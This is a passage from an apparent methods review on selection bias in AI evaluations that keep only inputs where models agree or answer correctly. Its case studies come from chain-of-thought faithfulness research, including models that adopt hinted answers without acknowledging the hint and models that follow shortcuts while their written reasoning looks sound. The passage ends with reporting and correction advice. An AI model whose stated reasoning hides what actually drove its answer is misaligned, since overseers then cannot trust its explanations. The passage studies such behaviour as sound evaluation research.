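#### How much of the gap comes from difficulty

Some of the gap arises because correct answers come disproportionately from simpler problems. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the problems with one editable operation but 30% of those with 11. Differences in the number of editable operations account for 42.8% of its gap (95% interval 27% to 69%). The rest arises among problems with the same number of operations.

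Grouping problems instead by how far the edit moved the correct answer lowered the share to 26.6%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of operations accounts for 21.9%, but the interval runs from −39% to 112%, so the estimate is of little use.

#### What compliance measures

Pan and Pan posed each edited version as a separate problem without showing the model its earlier reasoning, so the test never changed a step in a chain that the model had written. Compliance is therefore close to accuracy on a variant of the problem, and the main result may only mean that a model that solves one problem is more likely to solve a similar one.

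Results on the longest problems support this reading. On problems with 11 operations, GLM-5.3 solved 30% of the originals but 55% of the edited versions, probably because the edit supplies an intermediate value and the model no longer has to work out the steps before it.

The researchers also counted missing or unreadable answers as failures. GLM-5.3 had 72 of these, 41 of them on problems whose original versions it had got wrong, so the rule lowers the score for all problems more than the score for solved ones. Leaving these answers out narrows GLM-5.3's gap only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.1 points, while GLM-5.2's falls from 1.6 to 0.9.

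#### When correctness and agreement coincide

As the second section explained, selecting on agreement with a model that is almost always right is nearly the same as selecting on correctness. Suppose a second model solved 95% of these arithmetic problems and its errors fell at random. Apart from a few problems on which both models gave the same wrong answer, the inputs on which they agreed would be a random 95% of the problems that GLM-5.3 solved. The expected gap in GLM-5.3's compliance would again be about 7 points.

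This applies only to the weaker model's reasoning. Pan and Pan didn't test how selecting on a weaker model's success changes a stronger model's score.

### Which answers other studies count

Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers on faithfulness and related evaluations and found that the papers calculate scores on very different sets of answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for example, averaged over all their samples of reasoning, right or wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues examined only correct answers when they looked for shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Bogdan and colleagues used only correct answers on MMLU but a balanced mix of right and wrong ones on MATH.

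Other papers select on something other than whether the answer is correct. Yanda Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint changed the model's answer to the one the hint suggested. Hints probably sway a model more easily on questions that are hard for it, so this rule may favour hard questions, whereas a correctness filter favours easy ones. Mittal and Arike started from reasoning chains in which people had labelled every step correct, so they selected on the reasoning rather than the answer.

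Two papers could therefore report different faithfulness scores for the same model using the same test. The review doesn't show how common each rule is, because Pan and Pan didn't choose the 18 papers systematically.

### Selecting answers that reasoning doesn't change

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used a rule based on agreement between two answers from the same model. The researchers tested four small open models on four multiple-choice datasets. They had a model write its reasoning for a question, then split that reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model until the sentence became less likely, then asked the copy to answer without writing any reasoning. They counted the original reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer. This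 happened for 22% to 71% of the questions they scored, depending on the model and dataset.

The test only makes sense if the original model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. If it answers B directly but C after reasoning, the written steps support C, and making the model unlearn them can't show why it chose B. Tutek and colleagues therefore scored only the questions on which the two answers matched, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

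The researchers don't state how many questions they kept, but the number can be inferred from their percentages. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed 39.58% of the answers and inserting mistakes changed 16.15%. These are 76 and 31 questions out of 192, so the researchers kept 192 of the original 230, or 83%. Similar calculations show that they kept roughly 70% to 90% of the questions for the other models and datasets.

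#### The reasoning this leaves out

The selection discards the questions on which writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer, and a changed answer is the clearest sign that the reasoning mattered. On 228 sports questions, the model Phi-3 was 61.0% accurate without reasoning and 78.9% accurate with it, so reasoning must have corrected the answer on at least 17.9% of the questions, or about 40. The selection discarded all of these, out of about 65 discarded in total.

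The remaining questions are ones the model can answer in the same way without writing anything down. The test can show whether the model's stated reasons match the knowledge it uses when answering directly, but not how it uses written steps to reach answers it couldn't otherwise reach, which is often what people want to know about frontier models on hard problems.

Tutek and colleagues also checked whether unlearning changed the reasoning a model wrote afterwards. An AI judge decided that the old and new reasoning supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases. But the researchers included only cases where the model's answer had changed both with and without reasoning. New reasoning that leads to a new answer will usually support it, so this selection makes a high percentage likely.

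*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that unlearning irrelevant facts, or text with shuffled words, also produces substantial faithfulness scores. Some answers in the original study may therefore have changed because of side effects of the training rather than because the model had lost a reason for its answer.

#### A follow-up with hints

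In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied the same unlearning test to a much narrower set of cases. They added hints to questions and kept the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer but, according to an AI judge, didn't acknowledge the hint in its reasoning. Hint tests usually count such reasoning as unfaithful. For the unlearning test, the model also had to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and its reasoning couldn't be empty. The table sums the published counts across three datasets and three kinds of hint.

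| Model | Switched without acknowledging the hint | Usable for the unlearning test | Faithful, share of usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 3,155 (69%) | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 400 (54%) | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 122 (5%) | 77% |

Nearly all of Llama-3-8B's cases were excluded, largely because the model often wrote no usable reasoning after seeing a hint. For Llama-3.2-3B, 304 of the 400 usable cases (76%) counted as faithful. Another 345 cases could not be scored, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 41%, if none of them were faithful, to 87%, if all of them were.

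Zaman and Srivastava use these results to argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Some examples are enough to support that argument, so the missing cases don't weaken it much. They would matter a lot in a comparison of how faithful the three models are.

The study also shows how much the effect of selecting inputs depends on the test. When the researchers replaced Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning with three dots, its answer changed in 302 of the 745 cases. The requirement for matching answers excluded 345 cases. These two groups probably overlap heavily, because asking for an answer after three dots is almost the same as asking for it without reasoning. In the remaining 400 cases, replacing the reasoning with dots would therefore seldom change the answer, even though the unlearning test scored 76% of them as faithful.

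### Why the bias can go either way

As the covariance formula showed, the direction of the bias depends on whether the measured property is more or less common where the models agree. A selection that favours easy questions will therefore tend to overstate how often models handle edited problems correctly, which they do more often on easy problems, and understate how often they depend on their written reasoning, which is more common on hard ones.

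The next table applies this to the example from the second section, in which a small model and a frontier model agreed on 617 of 1,000 questions. The compliance rates are invented. The rates for corrupted steps are rounded from Jia and Mu, with GSM8K standing in for easy questions, MMLU for medium ones and BIG-Bench Hard for hard ones.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full set | Agreed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
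| Share of the full set | 40% | 30% | 30% | | |
| Share of the agreed inputs | 61% | 27% | 12% | | |
| Right on an edited problem | 90% | 60% | 40% | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong after a corrupted step | 4% | 22% | 41% | 21% | 13% |

On inputs where models agree, the model being tested appears better at following a change in the problem and less dependent on its written reasoning. A researcher could report either result as a measure of faithfulness, but the first would overestimate faithfulness on the full set of inputs and the second would underestimate it.

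#### A test on medical questions

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found a gap in the opposite direction from the one in arithmetic. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Removing a concept changed the answer 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. Keeping only correct answers would therefore make the stated reasons look less important.

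The study also grouped questions by how many of the six models answered them correctly, which is closer to selecting on agreement between models. Removing a concept changed the answers of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, about 13% of the time on average, but 3.5% of the time on the 102 easiest questions and 38% on the 23 hardest. Keeping only the questions that most of the models got right would have cut that average by almost three-quarters.

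Unstable answers could explain part of this. Models often give wrong answers with low confidence, so these answers may change when a researcher repeats the question. Consistent with this, Bolla and colleagues found higher scores for answers that varied more between repeated attempts. A fairer measure would subtract how often the answer changes when nothing has been removed. The test also alters the question rather than the reasoning, so a model could pass it without using its written steps.

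#### Shortcuts that lead to right and wrong answers

Selection can also hide a model's use of shortcuts, even among equally difficult questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* shows that a model's reasoning can matter very little when a shortcut, such as a hint, is available. Without a hint, the small model Qwen3-1.7B usually wrote at least one step that made a lasting difference to the likely outcome. With a hint, it gave the hinted answer 95% of the time, and usually none of its steps made such a difference.

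A correctness filter tends to keep cases where a model relied on a hint only if the hint was right. In a small side experiment, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a value stated in the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed a wrong value in all 12 cases that could reveal this and got all 12 problems wrong, so the filter would discard them all. In an earlier experiment with different wording, GLM-5.3 used a stated value on 5 of 50 problems. The value was correct each time, so all five would stay in the sample. The filter therefore removes the cases where the shortcut is easiest to detect, leaving those where it looks like good reasoning.

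Selecting for agreement, unlike selecting for correct answers, would keep a problem where two models followed the same wrong value. The agreed inputs could then contain more evidence of the shortcut than a set of correct answers would.

Pan and Pan also show mathematically that a correctness filter can reverse a comparison between two models. In one simulated case, model A depends on its written reasoning for 45% of problems and model B for 70%. Among problems answered correctly, the figures are 50% for A and 31% for B. But this example assumes that reasoning almost never succeeds without help from a shortcut and that shortcuts are almost never available to B, so B would answer only about 2.5% of the problems correctly. Raising the success rate of unaided reasoning from 0.1% to 10% reduced the number of reversals from 16,224 to 3 among the 39,999 simulated versions of model A.

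## How can the bias be measured, corrected or avoided?

Some claims need no correction. For those that do, the surest remedy is to measure the property of interest on the discarded inputs too, or on a random sample of them. A researcher who can't do that can reweight the inputs on which the models agree, which needs stronger assumptions, or calculate worst-case limits on the error, which are often wide.

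### When no correction is needed

A claim limited to the inputs on which the models agree is fine. In the opening example, the frontier model wrote an average of 900 words on the 800 questions where the models agreed, but it would be misleading for an abstract to shorten this to "the frontier model writes an average of 900 words". Someone who wants one particular answer explained, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, also loses nothing if other answers go unexplained.

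Correction is also unnecessary if the property is unrelated to agreement, because the covariance in the bias formula is then zero. Researchers rarely know this in advance and can't learn it from the agreed inputs, but they can check a small sample of the discarded ones. In the invented example with 617 agreed questions out of 1,000, measuring a yes-or-no property on 50 of the discarded questions would be enough to estimate the bias to within about 5 percentage points.

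### Measuring the discarded inputs

Many properties of a frontier model's answers, such as how long the reasoning is or whether it mentions a hint, don't depend on the small model. A researcher can record them for every question, so there is no reason to filter. Pan and Pan recommend scoring all of a model's answers, right or wrong, wherever the test allows it, and otherwise stating which answers the score covers.

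When a study keeps only the questions on which models agree, a useful report gives the result for those questions, the result for the full set, and the share of questions kept. In the invented example, the frontier model depends on multi-step reasoning for 30.5% of the agreed questions and 46% of the full set, and 61.7% of the questions are kept. Readers can then calculate that the figure for the discarded questions is 71%.

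If measuring the property is expensive, a random sample of the discarded questions will do. Suppose the researcher examines 100 of the 383 and finds that 71 depend on multi-step reasoning. The estimate for the full set is

0.617 × 30.5% + 0.383 × 71% = 46%,

with a margin of error of about 3 points. The sample has to be random, since picking the most interesting disagreements would add a new selection bias.

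When a small model serves as a proxy for a frontier model, its explanations are of little use on questions the two models answer differently. Sampling can also help here, because the researcher can explain the frontier model directly on a few of those questions. This costs a little over $2 per question for GPT-4o.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested a similar idea with hospital records. They trained models to predict the results of three laboratory tests and simulated an alert that advised doctors not to order a test with a predictable result. If doctors always followed the advice, the hospital would never see the results that the model predicted with the most confidence, and could judge the model only on the harder cases. This made the models look up to 20% worse than they were.

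Their solution was to withhold some alerts at random. If the system withholds 5% of them, each test that goes ahead as a result counts 20 times, because it also represents 19 others that nobody ordered. The corrected estimates matched the models' true performance on average, but they became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank. A researcher who filters for agreement could likewise keep a random tenth of the disagreements and count each one ten times.

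### Reweighting by difficulty

Suppose the researcher can't measure the property on any of the discarded questions but does know how difficult each question is. The agreed questions can then stand in for the discarded ones at the same level. If *g* is the agreement rate at a question's level, each agreed question gets a weight of 1/*g*, and the estimate for the full set is

(sum of *Y*/*g*) / (sum of 1/*g*),

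where both sums run over the agreed questions. In the invented example, this recovers the true figure of 46%.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed questions | 376 | 166 | 75 | 617 |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 55% | 25% | 62% |
| Weight of each agreed question | 1.06 | 1.81 | 4 | |
| Questions they stand for | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Dependence on multi-step reasoning | 10% | 50% | 90% | 46% |

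The estimate loses some precision because it weights the 75 hard questions heavily. The usual way to measure this loss is to divide the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 617 weighted questions give about as much precision as 460 equally weighted ones.

#### What reweighting assumes

The method works only if, among questions at the same level, the property is unrelated to whether the models agree. It fails in the second section's example where the models agree more often on hard questions that the frontier model answers by a shortcut. In that example, reweighting raises the overall estimate from 28.3% to 40.6%, which is still 5.4 percentage points too low, and the remaining error cannot be detected from the questions on which the models agree.

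Corbin and colleagues show how well reweighting can work when its assumptions hold. They simulated 10,000 patients and a model that was 75% accurate. The model's measured accuracy fell to 63% when hard cases were more likely to enter the data, and rose to 85% when easy cases were. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of being included brought both figures back to 75%, though the interval around the estimate widened from about 1 percentage point to 5.

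This is close to a best case, because the researchers had set each patient's chance of inclusion. Because that chance depended only on information the model could see, the selection did not distort the model's *calibration*, meaning how well its stated probabilities match what happens. Selecting on agreement would distort it, because two models agree more often when the frontier model is right. In an earlier example, a frontier model was right on 90% of all questions but 97% of the agreed ones. If it had stated 90% confidence every time, it would have been well calibrated over the full set but looked underconfident on the agreed questions.

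#### How much reweighting removed in practice

Pan and Pan tried reweighting on their arithmetic problems, measuring difficulty by the number of editable operations. Because they had scored every edited problem, they could compare GLM-5.3's reweighted compliance with its true compliance.

| | Compliance | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problems, unweighted | 58.1% | |
| Weighted, assuming success changes smoothly with the number of operations | 56.4% | 23% |
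| Weighted by the actual success rate for each number of operations | 55.5% | 34% |
| All problems | 50.7% | 100% |

Reweighting corrects too little partly because the number of operations is a crude guide to difficulty. GLM-5.3 handled 55% of the edited problems with 11 operations but 32% of those with seven. The part of the gap that arises among problems with the same number of operations was also larger at five or more operations, and reweighting gives those problems more influence. A researcher who had scored only the solved problems would have seen the estimate fall by 2 or 3 points and could not have known that it should have fallen by 7.

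Finer measures of difficulty may help, particularly if they come from other models. A researcher could also group questions by subject or by whether they contain a known shortcut. But each extra division leaves fewer questions in each group on which the models agree. If they agree on only two of the 40 questions in a group, each of those two gets a weight of 20, and one unusual question can noticeably shift the result.

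#### Questions that never produce agreement

Reweighting cannot correct for a type of question on which the models never agree, because the sample contains no such questions to weight. If the models in the example agreed on none of the hard questions, the reweighted estimate would cover only the easy and medium ones and be 27%.

The gap is harder to notice when the questions on which the models never agree make up only part of a difficulty level. Suppose the models never agree on half of the hard questions and agree on 50% of the other half. The agreement rate for hard questions is still 25% and the weights are the same as before, but the 75 agreed questions now provide no information about half of the hard ones. This may well happen when a frontier model has an ability that the small model lacks.

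Multiple-choice tests partly avoid the bias, because a small model that guesses will sometimes match the frontier model's answer by luck. These matches can show how the frontier model behaves on questions where the small model guesses, but not why it behaves that way.

### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who knows nothing about the discarded questions can still calculate how far off the result could be. In the example, if none of the discarded questions depend on multi-step reasoning, the figure for the full set is 0.617 × 30.5% = 18.8%. If all of them do, it is 18.8% + 38.3% = 57.1%. The true figure must lie between these limits, apart from any error in measuring the agreed questions.

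The distance between the bounds equals the share of questions discarded. If 95% of questions were retained, the bounds would be only 5 points apart, which may be good enough. At 61.7%, they are 38.3 points apart, which is too wide for most purposes, and the problem is worse when comparing models. To be certain that one frontier model depends on multi-step reasoning more than another over the full set, a researcher would need a gap of more than 62 points on the agreed questions (0.383/0.617).

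The range narrows if the researcher assumes that the discarded questions depend on multi-step reasoning at least as often as the agreed ones do. The lower limit then rises from 18.8% to 30.5%. This assumption seems reasonable when the discarded questions are harder, but the researcher should state it so that readers can reject it if they disagree.

Bounds of this kind also need a property with a minimum and a maximum, such as a percentage. Without an output limit, the length of a model's reasoning has no maximum, so a few very long answers to the discarded questions could raise the average by any amount.

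### Agreement that depends on luck

The remedies so far treat agreement as a fixed property of an input, but if a researcher takes only one answer from each model, the models agree on some inputs by chance.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that a similar kind of luck had caused much of a well-known drop in accuracy. ImageNet-v2 is a set of test images that other researchers collected to replicate ImageNet. Models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on it, even though its creators had matched the new images to the old ones on how often people said the label fitted, based on answers from about ten people per image.

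The new images came from a pool in which most candidates were worse than the images in ImageNet. A candidate that seven out of ten people accepted was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a poor image that had scored well by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins that can only land heads, and only flipping them again would show the difference.

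The researchers then showed each image to 40 new people. These people accepted the new images less often than the old ones (80.7% against 85.2%), whereas people in the original measurements had accepted the new images slightly more often (73% against 71%). After the researchers corrected for this difference and for the noise that remained with 40 people, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. When they repeated the original matching with five people per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

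#### Repeating the questions

The same thing can happen with two language models. In this invented example, they always agree on 400 questions and match 30% of the time on the other 600. With one answer from each model, the researcher would expect them to agree on 580 questions, the 400 plus another 180 by luck. If both models answered those 580 again, the researcher would expect them to agree on only 454, or 78%.

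Requiring the models to match five times in a row would leave the 400 reliable questions and one or two that matched by chance. This would make the agreed set more stable, but the stricter rule would probably favour easy questions even more. Repetition also doesn't remove shared mistakes, since models often repeat them.

Researchers can make better use of repeated answers by estimating how often the models agree on each question, then weighting each agreed question by the inverse of that rate. For example, if the models agree 30% of the time on each of 600 questions, they will agree on about 180 in a single run. Each of those 180 gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so together they represent all 600. This method needs no measure of difficulty, but it can't recover questions on which the models never agree.

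The estimates should come from new answers, because the answers that put a question in the agreed set match by definition. Engstrom and colleagues found this problem in the original ImageNet-v2 data. The people whose judgements were used to select the images gave those images average scores 2 to 3 points higher than other people did.

With only a few repeats, the estimated rates will themselves be noisy. Engstrom and colleagues dealt with the noise left in their own measurements partly by using the *jackknife*, which recalculates a result with one measurement left out at a time. If there are *n* measurements, the estimated bias is

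(*n* − 1) × (average result with one left out − result with all *n*).

Subtracting this bias reduced the remaining drop in accuracy from 5.7 points to 4.6. The final figure of 3.6 points came from a statistical model of how people's judgements vary.

### Choosing inputs on which models disagree

A researcher who wants to know how two models differ can look for disagreement instead. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared image-recognition networks as models of human vision. Ordinary test images rarely separate accurate networks, so the researchers made images on which two networks disagreed. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until, for example, network A saw a 7 and network B saw a 3. The score they maximised was the smallest of four numbers:

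- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

A high score means that both networks are confident but disagree, so at least one must be wrong. In the experiment with handwritten digits, 30 people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. Their judgements came closest to those of a network that models what each digit looks like. Networks that learn only to sort images into classes matched people less closely, and many of the images on which two such networks confidently disagreed looked meaningless to people.

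Testing the networks on images that make them disagree is an efficient way to find differences, but it doesn't show how often they differ on ordinary images. Some of the test images were also ambiguous to people, so those images may have no right answer.

#### Disagreement without an answer key

*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) used disagreement to build a difficult test in which a model decides whether a claim is correct according to a document. It didn't simply select claims that models got wrong, because that would also have selected errors in the answer key. Suppose 3% of 1,000 answers in a key are wrong and a model is 90% accurate. The model makes 97 real mistakes on the correctly labelled items and is marked wrong on another 27 that it got right, because the key is wrong. About 22% of its apparent mistakes are therefore errors in the key.

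Choosing items on which two models disagree avoids this problem because it doesn't use the answer key. But the models can still disagree because an item is ambiguous, and ambiguous items may be more likely to have a wrong label. Jacovi and colleagues checked ten examples from each source dataset and found at most one wrong label in each set of ten, but samples this small can't rule out a moderate error rate.

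The selection made the test harder. Four models that had no part in building it scored 3 to 7 points lower on it than on a random sample. Some of that drop came from another filter, which favoured claims that models misjudged without seeing the document. The scores of the models used for selection are less meaningful, and Jacovi and colleagues mark them as unreliable. When two models disagree on a true-or-false claim, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on such claims must add up to 100%.

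#### Removing easy items

Researchers can also remove the items that every model finds easy, which discards part of the agreed set. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) counts an item as easy if seven leading open models all answer it correctly with confidence above 0.8. By this definition, 64% of the school science questions in ARC, 35% of MMLU and 28% of CommonsenseQA were easy. The paper's method also removes near-duplicates and items that the models could answer from the options alone.

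After the filtering, models agreed less often, but their ranking hardly changed. This makes sense, because removing an item that every model gets right takes one correct answer from each. Average scores did change. The best model's accuracy on ARC fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, so a score on the filtered test is a poor guide to performance on the original.

Gupta and colleagues kept a random 10% of the easy items so that the test could still be used to detect a future model that failed them. Counting each of these items ten times would also largely undo the bias from removing the others. The researchers warn that items with wrong answers in the answer key may make up a larger share of the shortened test. If 3% of ARC's answers were wrong and none of those items counted as easy, about 7% of the remaining answers would be wrong.

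Filtering with one model is riskier. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to remove easy items from four language datasets. On one of these, MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering, and models built from the same base as the filter did especially badly. The remaining items also included too many on which human annotators had disagreed.

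Selecting inputs on which models disagree, or removing easy ones, tends to bias results in the opposite direction from keeping only inputs on which models agree. It also gives hard, ambiguous and mislabelled inputs too much influence. Researchers can still use disagreements to find differences between models, then use a random sample of the full set of inputs to estimate how common those differences are.

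### A finding that disappeared in the full data

Selection can create a relationship as well as shift an average, and a good way to check for either is to look at the unselected data. Choi (2026) did this in *Selection Shapes the Boundary* for a finding about how people label pairs of sentences. The evidence is indirect because those data were selected for agreement between people, not AI models.

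The finding, from an earlier study by Choi, was that people disagreed more about pairs whose second sentence contained a word such as "no" that changes what follows from a sentence. For example, "a dog is running" implies that an animal is running, but "no dog is running" doesn't imply that no animal is. The effect was −0.284 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative number means less agreement.

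That study used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per pair. Its creators had built most of it from pairs on which exactly three of five earlier annotators gave the same label. Choi therefore repeated the analysis on about 30,000 pairs from ChaosNLI's source collections, without selecting on agreement. All seven comparisons gave a slightly positive effect. The largest was +0.059, below the 0.10 that Choi had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

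Choi wrote the plan before running the analysis but kept it in a personal repository rather than a public registry, so readers have to trust the date. The seven comparisons also reuse the same three sets of sentences, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent results.

Selection is a plausible reason for the change, but not the only possible one. The earlier study measured agreement from 100 labels per pair and the new one from five, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. This difference is unlikely to explain the change, though, because a coarser measure would normally weaken an effect without reversing it. Errors in identifying the relevant words are also unlikely to explain it, since simulated random errors made the new effects smaller.

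Choi had planned to compare the two measures on the pairs that appeared in both studies, but couldn't because all of those pairs scored three out of five. Collecting 100 labels for a random sample of unselected pairs would be a more decisive test.

### A reporting checklist

A study that keeps only agreed inputs should report:

- **The agreement rule.** Which models had to agree, whether a shared wrong answer counted, and how many answers the researcher took from each model.
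- **The retention share.** The number of inputs before and after filtering, overall and by subject and difficulty, with the source of the difficulty ratings.
- **Shared mistakes.** How many agreed inputs both models got wrong, if there is an answer key, and how many of those have a faulty key.
- **Stability.** How often the models still agree on the kept inputs when asked again.
- **Results for both populations.** The result on the agreed inputs next to the result on the full set, or an estimate that includes a random sample of the discarded inputs.
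- **Any correction.** The reweighted estimate and its assumptions, the largest weight, and any types of input with no agreement at all. If reweighting isn't possible, the worst-case bounds.
- **The scope of the claim.** The words "on inputs where the models agree" in the abstract as well as the methods section, unless the study has evidence about the rest.
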